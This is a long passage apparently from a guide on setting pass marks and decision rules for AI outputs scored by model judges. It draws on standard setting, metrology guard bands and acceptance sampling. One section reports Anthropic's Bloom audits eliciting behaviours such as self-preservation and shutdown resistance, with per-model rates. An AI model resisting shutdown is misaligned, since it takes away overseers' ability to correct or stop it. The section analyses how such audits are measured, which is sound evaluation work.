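A relative pass mark makes this problem worse. Kassab and colleagues also describe a formula by Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten that starts from the score expected from guessing and adds 60% of the difference between that score and the score of a student at the 95th percentile. On a 120-question exam with four options per question, guessing is expected to earn 30 points. If the student at the 95th percentile scores 110, the pass mark is 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 78. Using this formula for summaries would raise the pass mark whenever a better model appeared, although the family doctor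 would still need the same facts.

### Borderline groups and bookmarks

O'Reilly's *Standard Setting* lists three other major methods: borderline group, contrasting groups and bookmark. The first two are easier to use with AI outputs because they start from people's judgments of whole performances.

In the borderline-group method, experts who haven't seen the scores pick out the candidates who seem to be on the line between passing and failing. The median score of that group becomes the pass mark. Suppose doctors read 200 summaries that passed the dose gate and call nine of them borderline. Their scores out of 80 are 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 65, 65, 70 and 70, so the pass mark is 65. The summary that omits only the blood test would now fail, although it passed under the Angoff mark. The spread of scores from 45 to 70 also suggests that the rubric doesn't measure quite what the doctors care about,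 and they should look at the summary that scored 45 before settling on a mark.

In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort clear cases into acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and the pass mark is the score that best separates the two groups.

Lau and colleagues did something very similar. Bankers rated the AI agents' work from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send), without using the rubrics. None of the work got a 5, so the researchers counted 4, "needs light edits", as acceptable. They then looked for a total score that matched these verdicts well. The 16% pass rate therefore estimates how much of GPT-5.4's work was nearly ready to send, which is a much lower standard than being ready for a client.

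Both methods need enough borderline outputs. A good system might produce only two borderline summaries in 200, in which case the hospital would have to add drafts from weaker models or insert faults into good ones.

In the bookmark method, examiners arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each expert places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a set level, often two in three. A statistical model of the exam converts that position into a score.

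The hospital could likewise order its criteria by how many summaries meet them. This makes sense only if a summary that meets a rarely met criterion nearly always meets the commonly met ones too. Mrs. Novak's summary breaks that pattern, since it fits on one page and names the specialist but gets the dose wrong. Doctors could instead order the summaries from worst to best and mark the first one they would accept, if they could agree on the order. The bookmark method, too, seems to be untried on AI outputs.

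### How a cut turns behavior scores into a headline

Researchers who audit models for bad behavior also convert scores into pass-fail results. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that tests a model for one chosen behavior, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents situations that might bring out the behavior, another plays the user, and a model judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how much of the behavior it contains. The main result, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

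Anthropic published these rates for 16 models. The rate for self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown, was 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the rate is 10%, the other 90% of conversations may still show some of the behavior, because a conversation that scores 6 counts the same as one that scores 1.

Moving the cut can change the rate considerably, even when the model's behavior stays the same. In one set of conversations, 60% scored 1 to 3, 24% scored 7 to 9, and the remaining 16% presumably scored 4 to 6. The rate is 24% with a cut at 7, but it would be 40% with a cut at 4.

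Moving the cut can even change which model looks worse. Here are two invented models:

| Share of conversations | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 to 3 | 70% | 40% |
| Score 4 to 6 | 0% | 40% |
| Score 7 to 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Rate with a cut at 7 | 30% | 20% |
| Rate with a cut at 4 | 30% | 60% |

Model X behaves badly less often, but its bad behavior is more severe. Neither cutoff ranks the models correctly for every purpose, so an audit should publish the whole distribution along with the rate.

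Gupta and colleagues prefer a high cut because scores in the middle of the scale are the least dependable. In a comparison with human scores on 40 conversations, the judge agreed most consistently at the low and high ends. Situations with middling average scores also gave the most varied results when repeated. A cut at 5 would fall among these less dependable scores. A cut at 7 avoids some of this problem, although a one-point error can still turn a 6 into a 7.

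Success rates over repeated attempts also depend on a cutoff. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) tested models 100 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A model that got a question right 60 times would pass if a majority of attempts had to be right, but fail if all of them did.

### One judge at four pass marks

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) of the University of Oxford measured how a judge's mistakes on single criteria affect pass-fail decisions. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Nearly every answer contained some of the facts, and Zhu often replaced a missing fact with a similar-sounding sentence that had different content. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdict on every fact was known.

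Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were complete enough to use. It gave credit for 10.4% of the missing facts but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Overall, 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong.

The share of correct pass-fail decisions was lower than the share of correct verdicts at three of the four pass marks. It was 96.1% when an answer needed four facts to pass, 92.8% with five, 90.0% with six and 91.7% with seven. A mistake changes the decision only if it moves the answer across the pass mark. For example, one answer about refrigerators contained five of the ten facts, but the judge counted six because it wrongly credited the answer with mentioning an expansion valve. This caused a false pass at a mark of six but made no difference at the other three marks. The answers contained 5.5 facts on average, so many were close to the marks of five and six.

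With this judge, a rule requiring all ten facts would pass a faultless answer about 99% of the time, but it would also wrongly pass an answer missing one fact about 10% of the time.

Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might remove many false passes. If the 30 unusable replies are counted as wrong decisions, accuracy with a pass mark of five falls from 92.8% to 79.5%. A real system needs a rule for unusable replies, such as running the judge again or sending the answer to a person.

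Zhu's constructed answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which probably made judging easier than it would be with real answers. The study also tested only one judge.

### Why a reliability score may describe the test set

Measuring false passes requires outputs with known correct verdicts, which take a lot of work to produce. Some evaluators therefore use reliability statistics from educational testing, which can be calculated from the judge's verdicts alone. Zhu shows that these statistics can be misleading.

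One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test separate strong answers from weak ones:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that get credit for item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. In Zhu's test set, each fact appeared in about 55% of the answers and the true totals had a standard deviation of 2.16. This gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.475/4.67), or about 0.52.

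That calculation used only the correct verdicts, so a judge that never makes a mistake would get 0.52. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts also gave 0.52. This value reflects a property of the answers, so it isn't evidence that the judge is mediocre.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. If their totals had a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2.16, KR-20 would fall to 0.04 even with perfect judging. In Zhu's simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the spread of quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

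Two other statistics look more like measures of pass-fail accuracy. The *dependability index* compares how far answers truly are from the pass mark with how far their measured scores are from it. It was only 0.54 to 0.68 for error-free verdicts. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* estimates whether an answer would get the same result if judged by its true score on a wider set of possible items. It was 0.75 to 0.85 for error-free verdicts, because ten items are only a small sample of those the test could have included.

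These statistics can help someone improve a checklist. To learn about the judge, a team needs to either compare the judge's verdicts with correct ones for at least some outputs, or reword the judge's instructions and see how much the verdicts change. Zhu recommends reporting each item's false-pass and false-fail rates, and putting any reliability statistic beside the value that error-free verdicts would give.

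### Comparing judges across cuts

A pass mark set with one judge may not work for another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. In the worst case, a fixed pass mark wrongly failed 56% of essays. Adjusting the judge's scores to match a human-graded sample reduced this to 10%. A sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that this adjustment can correct. Averaging repeated grades from the same judge made its scores steadier but no more accurate.

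Differences in strictness also make it hard to tell which judge is better. Suppose two judges score summaries from 0 to 100, and anything below a cut fails:

| | Bad summaries caught | Good summaries failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, cut at 60 | 70% | 10% |
| Judge 1, cut at 80 (default) | 90% | 30% |
| Judge 2, cut at 60 (default) | 80% | 10% |
| Judge 2, cut at 80 | 95% | 30% |

When the pass marks are set so that each judge fails 10% of good summaries, judge 2 catches 80% of bad ones and judge 1 catches 70%. Judge 2 also catches more when each fails 30%. Judge 1 catches more at the default pass marks only because its default is stricter.

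In August 2026, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) argued that evaluators should never compare judges at their defaults. Instead, they should ask each judge for a graded score, apply a range of cuts themselves, and compare the judges either across the whole range or at cuts where the judges make the same number of mistakes of one kind. This works even for a commercial model whose internal settings are hidden, though a judge that uses only a few grades offers fewer cuts to choose from.

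Chen and colleagues tested seven judges, mostly small and inexpensive models, on edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style and should not have affected the verdict. Others should have changed it because they made the claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed, which a majority of three human readers confirmed. The researchers set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the harmless edits did not change its verdict. At those cutoffs, the judges detected only 32% of the harmful edits on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9%.

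The judges detected 38% of edits that deleted a condition and 21% of those that deleted a hedge such as "may". The ward summary that changed "Mrs. Lee can go home if her daughter can collect her" to "Mrs. Lee will go home" contained an error of this kind. A hospital using one of these judges, with a pass mark lenient enough to allow harmless rewording, should expect it to miss most such errors.

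## Deciding near the limit when the measurement is uncertain

A pass mark of 70 is hard to apply if the judge's scores can be several points off. A summary that scores 71 may deserve a 67, and one that scores 68 may deserve a 72. Engineers have the same problem with every ruler and voltmeter, and they deal with it by using two limits instead of one.

The method comes from OIML's guide on conformity, which engineers call JCGM 106. The guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. A *decision rule*, written in advance, connects the two by stating how measurement uncertainty affects the verdict. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks that laboratories are competent, gives worked examples in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (LAB 48, 2024).

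### From simple acceptance to a third outcome

The simplest rule, *simple acceptance*, uses the same number for both limits. If errors are equally likely in either direction, an item that measures exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. This may not matter much if the instrument is precise, because few items will fall so close to the limit.

Simple acceptance therefore needs a cap on the uncertainty. In an example from UKAS, an item's error must be within 1 of zero and is measured as 0.5. The measurement's *standard uncertainty* is a standard deviation that describes how far off the measurement typically is. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly meets the requirement. The chance falls to 37% if the uncertainty is 2, and to 8% if it is 10. Without a cap, the item passes in all three cases. Some customers offer to accept the risk of ignoring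 uncertainty, but UKAS objects that nobody can know how large that risk is.

A guard band makes the acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance limit. Suppose a part may be up to 0.02 mm too large or too small, and the instrument's 95% uncertainty is 0.002 mm, meaning the true size is within 0.002 mm of the measured size 95% of the time. The laboratory passes the part only if it measures within 0.018 mm of the target. Even a part that measures 0.018 mm off has only a 2.5% chance of being outside the tolerance.

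A rule can also have a third outcome. In another UKAS example, a pressure must not exceed 120 kilopascals. A reading up to 120 passes, a reading above 130 fails, and a reading in between requires a retest. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, then the world association of laboratory accreditors, describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional outcomes apply to results within one guard band of the limit. According to UKAS (2026), ILAC's successor has reissued the guidelines without technical changes.

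ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring anything, because the same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. A team that chose its guard band after seeing a new model's scores could pick the width that gave the verdict it wanted.

### Trading one mistake for another

OIML calls the risk of a false pass the *consumer's risk*, because the buyer usually bears the cost of a bad item. The risk of a false fail is the *producer's risk*, because the producer can't sell a good item that failed.

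One of its examples is a machine that makes resistors of 1,500 ohms, with a tolerance of 0.2 ohms either way. About 90 of every 100 resistors are within the tolerance. The factory tests them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, and passes only those within 0.18 ohms of the target. OIML calculates the results with this guard band, and the same calculation without one gives the other column:

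| Of 100 resistors | No guard band | Guard band of 0.02 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad ones that pass | 2 | 1 |
| Good ones that fail | 4 | 7 |

The guard band keeps one more bad resistor from reaching customers but makes the factory reject three more good ones. A wider band would reject even more good resistors for each additional bad one it caught, since few bad ones would remain.

A more precise measurement can reduce both risks at once. In another OIML example with no guard band, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth lowers the consumer's risk from about 0.1% to 0.04% and the producer's risk from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether the better instrument is worth buying depends on its price and how much the mistakes cost.

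Sometimes the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. If police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, and their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h. *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories* (Čop, 2023) explains that European food inspectors follow a similar rule for pesticide residues, treating a food as over the limit only if the measured residue exceeds the limit by more than the measurement's uncertainty. In both cases the authority has to show that someone broke a rule. A hospital that sends out summaries without a doctor's review must instead show that they are good enough, because a false pass harms the patient.

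Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, treat the choice of rule as a business decision. Estimating the uncertainty is a technical job, but the right balance between wrongly passing and wrongly failing an item depends on the consequences of each for that product.

### A borderline band for a rubric score

Suppose the hospital requires discharge summaries to have a true score of at least 70 out of 100. The judge's standard uncertainty is 4 points, and the hospital wants at most a 5% risk that a summary it passes is really below 70. If the judge's errors follow a normal curve, the chance that a summary deserves at least 70 is

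Φ((measured score − 70) / 4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. This share reaches 95% at 1.645, so the acceptance limit is 70 + 1.645 × 4, or about 76.6. By the same reasoning, a summary that scores below 70 − 1.645 × 4, or about 63.4, has less than a 5% chance of deserving a pass. The scores between these limits form the borderline band.

| Measured score | Chance that the true score is at least 70 | Decision |
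|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | Fail |
| 66 | 16% | Review |
| 70 | 50% | Review |
| 74 | 84% | Review |
| 80 | 99.4% | Pass |

A summary that scores 74 is probably acceptable. But if the hospital sent out every summary with that score, about one in six would be below the standard.

Many summaries can fall within the band. If their true scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 8, about 32% of the summaries will need review. Halving the judge's uncertainty to 2 points would narrow the band to 66.7–73.3 and cut the share to about 15%.

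The two limits don't have to be the same distance from 70. Suppose a review costs $10 in a doctor's time and always correctly determines whether the summary is good, while a false pass costs $200 on average. Passing a summary without review is cheaper only when the chance that it is bad is below 10/200, or 5%, which gives the upper limit of 76.6. A false fail may cost only $50, because the model can write another summary. Failing a summary without review is then cheaper whenever the chance that it is good is below 10/50, or 20%. This raises the lower limit from 63.4 to 66.6, so doctors review fewer summaries.

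Retesting can undo the protection if the rule for it is poorly designed. Suppose a summary's true score is just under 70 and the judge's errors are independent each time it grades. Each grading has about a 5% chance of landing above the band and about the same chance of landing below it. If the hospital keeps regrading until the score leaves the band, the summary has almost a 50% chance of passing. The hospital should instead average all the gradings or send the summary to a person whose judgment is more accurate. The rule should also state what happens to a summary that is still in doubt after that.

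### Estimating the judge's uncertainty

OIML describes how a laboratory sets a guard band for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not give to livestock. Some animals produce it naturally, so a sample becomes suspect only above 2 micrograms per liter. The laboratory adds an amount of nandrolone close to that limit to ten clean samples and measures them, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.20. An estimate from ten samples is uncertain, so the laboratory multiplies it by 1.83 instead of 1.645. This gives a guard band of 0.37, so the laboratory treats a sample as suspect if it measures 2.37 micrograms per liter or more.

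Nobody can add a known amount of quality to a summary, but the hospital can do something similar with repeated grading and a panel of doctors:

1. Choose 40 real summaries that score near 70, because the judge's errors may be larger or smaller elsewhere on the scale.
2. Have the judge grade each summary ten times. Suppose the scores for the same summary typically have a standard deviation of 2.4.
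3. Have the panel grade the same summaries. If the judge's scores are five points higher on average, subtract five from all its future scores.
4. Compare the judge's average for each summary, after this correction, with the panel's. Suppose the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 3.2.
5. Combine the two: √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4.0.

Averaging ten gradings of every new summary would shrink the first part to about 0.8, but the total would fall only to 3.3, because the judge tends to make the same error each time it grades a particular summary. The panel's own errors also add to the 3.2, so a small panel will make the judge look worse than it is.

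The calculation assumes that the errors are roughly normal and about the same size throughout the band, that new summaries resemble the 40 in the test, and that the hospital knows little about a summary's quality before grading it. The last assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose one system's true scores average 80 and another's average 60, both with a standard deviation of 8. A summary that measures 76.6 has about a 2% chance of truly being below 70 if it comes from the first system and about an 18% chance if it comes from the second, because an unusually high score from a weak system is more likely to have been raised by measurement error. The hospital should therefore use a wider guard band for a system that usually does badly.

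### When there is no single true score

OIML limits its guide to items with one measurable quantity that has an "essentially unique true value". A rubric score fits this description badly, unlike the length of a steel bar.

A rubric score combines several qualities. Čop warns that when a laboratory has measured several properties of a sample, a general statement that the sample conforms can mislead. A guard band on the total score would not catch a wrong dose, so a gate such as the dose needs its own estimate of how often the judge wrongly passes it.

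The grades behind the score often only rank outputs from worse to better. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 on a clarity scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An uncertainty of 4 points in the score may therefore mean a small difference in quality in one part of the scale and a large one in another.

People may also disagree about what the true score is. If half the doctors would always give a summary 60 and the other half would always give it 80, the average is 70, a score none of them would give. The hospital can define the true score as the average across all the family doctors it serves. The arithmetic is then valid, but the result depends on the hospital's choice of whose opinions to average.

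UKAS's guidance on qualitative tests gives the example of a laboratory that soaks and dries a piece of cloth, after which an inspector classifies the fading as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. UKAS considers it meaningless to calculate the uncertainty of "moderate". Instead, the laboratory controls everything it can measure, such as the soaking time and temperature, and regularly tests the inspector on reference samples. Its report gives the classification and the inspector's error rate on those samples, which is below 0.5% in the example.

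A team can treat a model judge the same way by fixing the model version, the instructions and the documents the judge receives, then testing the judge regularly on outputs whose grades experts have agreed on. But to demonstrate an error rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, the judge would have to grade about 600 of these reference outputs without a mistake. The judge in *Autorubric*'s chatbot test had an error rate far above 0.5% on qualities such as naturalness. Experts also have to agree on the grade of each reference output, so borderline outputs, where a judge's reliability matters most, are the hardest to include.

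UKAS also shows how to calculate risks for ordered levels without treating them as distances. Its example is a scale for how well a dye resists fading, but the method works for the shop's tone scale, which ran from −3 (much too cold) to +3 (much too flattering) with limits at −1 and +1. Suppose the judge may be one level too high, one level too low or exactly right, with equal probability:

| Judge's rating | Possible true levels | Chance that the tone is acceptable |
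|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, +1 | 100% |
| +1 | 0, +1, +2 | 67% |
| +2 | +1, +2, +3 | 33% |
| +3 | +2, +3 | 0% |

The negative ratings mirror these. If the shop tolerates a risk of at most 5% in either direction, it can pass only replies rated 0 and fail only those rated −3 or +3. Replies at the other four levels need review. A real judge won't make the three kinds of error equally often, so the shop should replace the equal chances with rates from its own reference replies. Even then, a judge that is often off by one level can settle very few cases on a seven-level scale.

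### Taguchi's objection

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi objected to treating every part inside the limits as good and every part outside them as bad. He argued that the loss to users grows smoothly as a part moves away from its target, and described it with a simple formula:

loss = k × (value − target)²

Here k converts the squared distance into money. Suppose a part that is 0.02 mm off target costs its user $4 in wear and repairs. A part 0.019 mm off then costs $3.61, and one 0.021 mm off costs $4.41. These two parts are nearly alike, yet with a limit at 0.02 mm one passes and the other fails. A perfect part costs its user nothing, but it gets the same result as the $3.61 part. Summaries with true scores of 69 and 71 are just as hard to tell apart. A team that counts only passes also has no reason to turn a 77 into a 90.

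The factory still has to ship each part or hold it back, however smoothly the loss grows. Taguchi's formula can help decide where to put the limit. If the factory can correct a part for $1 before shipping, the correction is worthwhile once the user's loss would exceed $1. That happens at 0.01 mm, so a limit of 0.02 mm would be too lax.

The value of a guard band also depends on how sharply harm changes at the limit. When the limit is set where shipping a part costs the same as correcting it, a wrong decision close to the limit does little harm either way, so the 50% risk under simple acceptance is less alarming than it sounds. Guard bands matter more when the harm jumps at the limit, as when a part no longer fits or a contract imposes a penalty. A hospital that reviews summaries near 70 should therefore check whether summaries just below the limit cause more harm than those just above it.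 If they don't, the doctors may do more good by spending that time on other work, such as checking doses.

### Judges that abstain

A model judge can carry out a retest of its own by looking for more evidence when it is unsure. In August 2026, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, described such a judge for answers to factual questions:

1. The judge decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct. The probabilities it assigns to the two verdicts show how unsure it is.
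2. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, software searches the web, and the judge decides again after reading the top three results.
4. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person to review.

The researchers set the thresholds using answers already known to be right or wrong. They choose the pair that lets the judge rule on the most answers while keeping its error rate below a target, such as 5%. To allow for luck, they compare the target with the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence. A judge that made two mistakes in 100 verdicts would not meet a 5% target, because its true error rate could be as high as 6.2%. A judge that made no mistakes would need at least 59 verdicts to meet it.

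Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to four sets of 2,000 questions. In every combination, the average error rate was at or below the target. But a strict target left most answers undecided. When Qwen3-14B judged a smaller model's answers to trivia questions, it ruled on all of them at a 20% target, 78% at 10%, and 21% at 5%. At the 5% target, no judge ruled on a larger share, and several ruled on almost none.

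Searching for evidence helped a lot with the looser targets. On one set of questions, with a target of 20%, another judge could rule on 7% of answers from its own knowledge and 82% with the search. But the additional evidence lowered the judges' confidence on 14 to 29% of the answers.

The guarantee differs from the hospital's 5% rule in two ways. It covers the average over all the verdicts a judge gives, so a verdict close to the threshold can be much riskier than 5%, and it counts false passes and false fails together. A hospital that mainly fears false passes would have to set the thresholds using only the summaries the judge passes. The proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments chose them by searching through the same answers used to estimate the error rate. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version that corrects for this search.

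They tested only answers that are right or wrong, and left graded and subjective qualities to future work. The method should suit the check for unsupported statements in the ward summary. An unsure judge could check the meeting transcript, much as the judges in the experiment searched the web, and nurses could supply correct verdicts for setting the thresholds. The method suits the shop's curt apology less well, because no search will settle whether the reply is too cold. Whoever reviews it will need the shop's rule for cases where both answers are reasonable.

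## Deciding whether the whole system passes

Once the shop has a rule for handling each doubtful reply, it still has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to answer customers at all. Suppose it allows at most 10% of replies to be unacceptable. Staff read 100 random replies and find seven bad ones. That is within the limit, but a different 100 might have contained four bad replies or eleven.

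### How many outputs to test

The shop can calculate how high the true rate of bad replies could plausibly be. If it were 12.7%, a sample of 100 would contain seven or fewer bad replies only 5% of the time, and at any higher rate this would happen even less often. So 12.7% is the 95% *upper confidence bound*. Because it is above 10%, the shop hasn't shown that the assistant meets the requirement. The matching lower bound is about 3.3%, so the shop hasn't shown that the assistant fails the requirement either.

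The table gives the largest number of bad replies that keeps the upper bound at or below 10%:

| Replies tested | Bad replies allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84 | Over 99% |

All four tests protect customers about equally, because a system that fails 10% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing any of them. But the small tests often reject good systems. For example, an assistant with half the permitted failure rate would usually fail a test of 29 replies.

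For larger samples, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If the limit is a and the shop tests n replies, the measured rate must be below

a − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 400 replies and a limit of 10%, the system passes if at most about 7.5% of the sampled replies fail. The gap between 7.5% and 10% works like a guard band for a single output, except that it allows for sampling error rather than measurement error.

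*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes this kind of rule for regulating AI. A regulator would certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed a limit fixed publicly in advance.

Fixing the size of the test in advance matters too. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 2.4% chance of passing a single run of the 100-reply test. If the shop runs the test on five fresh samples and keeps the best result, the chance rises to 11%.

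### Bullets, batches and model releases

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the method's early use to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so inspectors could not test every one, but testing none could have been disastrous in battle. In acceptance sampling, they tested a random sample from each batch, or *lot*, and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot.

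A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size and the most defects it allows. One plan in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* tests 52 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. The second plan below is a calculation by the same method, with twice the sample and twice the allowance:

| True share defective | Chance of acceptance: 52 items, up to 3 defects | Chance of acceptance: 104 items, up to 6 defects |
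|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 74% | 74% |
| 7% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 22% | 9% |

Engineers call a graph of these chances the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones more reliably.

To choose a plan, the producer and the buyer agree on two points on the curve. The *acceptable quality level* is a defect rate at which a lot should usually pass, and the *lot tolerance percent defective* is a rate at which it should rarely pass. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the customary risks are a 5% chance of rejecting a lot at the first rate and a 10% chance of accepting a lot at the second. If the two defect rates are 3% and 10%, the 104-item plan meets both risk limits.

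The names are easy to confuse. A shop that never wants to accept a system with a 10% failure rate might write "acceptable quality level: 10%" in its contract. It would then get a plan that passes most systems with that rate. The shop should have specified 10% as the tolerance limit, which is a failure rate at which the plan rejects most systems.

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes double sampling plans, in which the first sample can lead to acceptance, rejection or no decision. If there is no decision, inspectors take a second sample and decide from both together. Counting the first sample avoids the mistake of discarding an unlucky result and starting again.

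The quality of published work also depends on what happens to rejected batches. Suppose a publisher generates summaries in batches of 10,000 and uses the 52-item plan, and editors check every summary in a failed batch and repair the bad ones. If 3% of the summaries are bad to begin with, the editors will read an average of 753 per batch. If 10% are bad, they will read an average of 7,779, but only about 2.2% of the published summaries will be bad, because most batches get a full check. The share of published summaries that are bad peaks at about 3.7%, when roughly 6% are bad to begin with and most batches still pass. These figures assume that editors catch every fault.

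*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) applies sampling and other manufacturing methods to AI products, but the analogy with manufacturing has limits. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the latest edition of the main international standard, covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and it allows lighter inspection for suppliers with a good record. A new model version is arguably a new process, so the shop should not test it less just because the last version did well. Deciding whether to release a model is closer to judging an isolated lot, for which ISO has separate plans in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020).

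Even an isolated lot exists before anyone inspects it, but most of the replies that concern the shop have not been written yet. Complaints collected in July may be a poor guide to the ones that arrive before Christmas.

### How the judge's mistakes bias the rate

Reading thousands of replies takes time, so the shop may want a model judge to do it. Let m be the false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable replies that the judge passes, and f the false-fail rate, the share of acceptable replies that it fails. If the true failure rate is r, the share of replies that the judge fails will be

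judged rate = f(1 − r) + (1 − m)r = f + (1 − m − f)r.

Suppose m is 10% and f is 5%. When the true rate r is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When r is 10%, the measured rate is 13.5%, and when r is 50%, it is 47.5%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when r = f/(f + m), which is about 33% here, so systems below that rate look worse than they are and systems above it look better.

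A judge that once matched the human failure rate may not match it after the system changes. The judge in the first section passed 40 of 100 bad replies and failed 40 of 900 good ones. Its overall failure rate was correct only because those errors cancel out when the true rate is 10%. With the same error rates, the judge would report 5.6% if the true rate fell to 2%, and 21% if it rose to 30%.

As with the online listening tests, a high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out bias. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 54 model judges in two steps. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better.

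### Correcting the rate

If the shop knows m and f, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

r = (judged rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. To estimate m and f, people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded.

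Suppose staff label 400 replies and find 40 bad and 360 good. The judge passes four of the bad ones, so m is 10%, and fails 18 of the good ones, so f is 5%. It then grades 5,000 other replies and fails 600, or 12%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or 8.2%.

The correction moves the shop's best estimate from above the 10% limit to within it, but the estimate is less certain than one would expect from 5,000 verdicts. The confidence interval has to allow for sampling error in the 5,000 judged replies, the 40 bad replies used to estimate m and the 360 good ones used to estimate f. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 11%. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from f, because most replies are good and a small error in f affects nearly all of them.

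The correction still works if the labeled sample has an unusual share of bad replies. The shop could label extra bad ones to measure m better, as long as the judge treats them as it treats other bad replies. An update to the assistant can break that condition. If the old assistant's mistakes were blatant and the new one's are subtle, m will rise, and using the old value will make the new assistant look better than it is. A corrected rate below zero also suggests that something has changed. If the judge failed only 4% of replies, the formula would give −1.2%, so the 5% estimate of f would probably be too high for those replies.

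Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Is the judge worth using?

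Once people have labeled 400 replies, the shop could ignore the judge and calculate the failure rate from the labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge improves on that estimate, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If m and f are both 10%, the judge helps only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 5%, the range is 6% to 94%. A judge with error rates above about 15% never helps. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the judge's error rates must be below about 1% for it to help.

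By this test, none of the seven judges tried on Chatbot Arena was worth using, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-fail test. For the shop's limit, the steps are:

1. Set the limit on true failures, a = 10%, and the accepted risk of passing a system that breaks it, 5%.
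2. Estimate m and f from the 400 labeled replies. As before, they are 10% and 5%.
3. Convert the limit on true failures to a limit on judged failures: f + (1 − m − f)a = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5%.
4. Tighten that limit to allow for error in all three samples. The combined standard error is

   √(0.135 × 0.865/5,000 + 0.10² × 0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.90² × 0.05 × 0.95/360) = 1.24 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.0 points, so the cutoff is 11.5%. The judge then grades the 5,000 other replies, and the assistant passes if the judge fails fewer than 11.5% of them.

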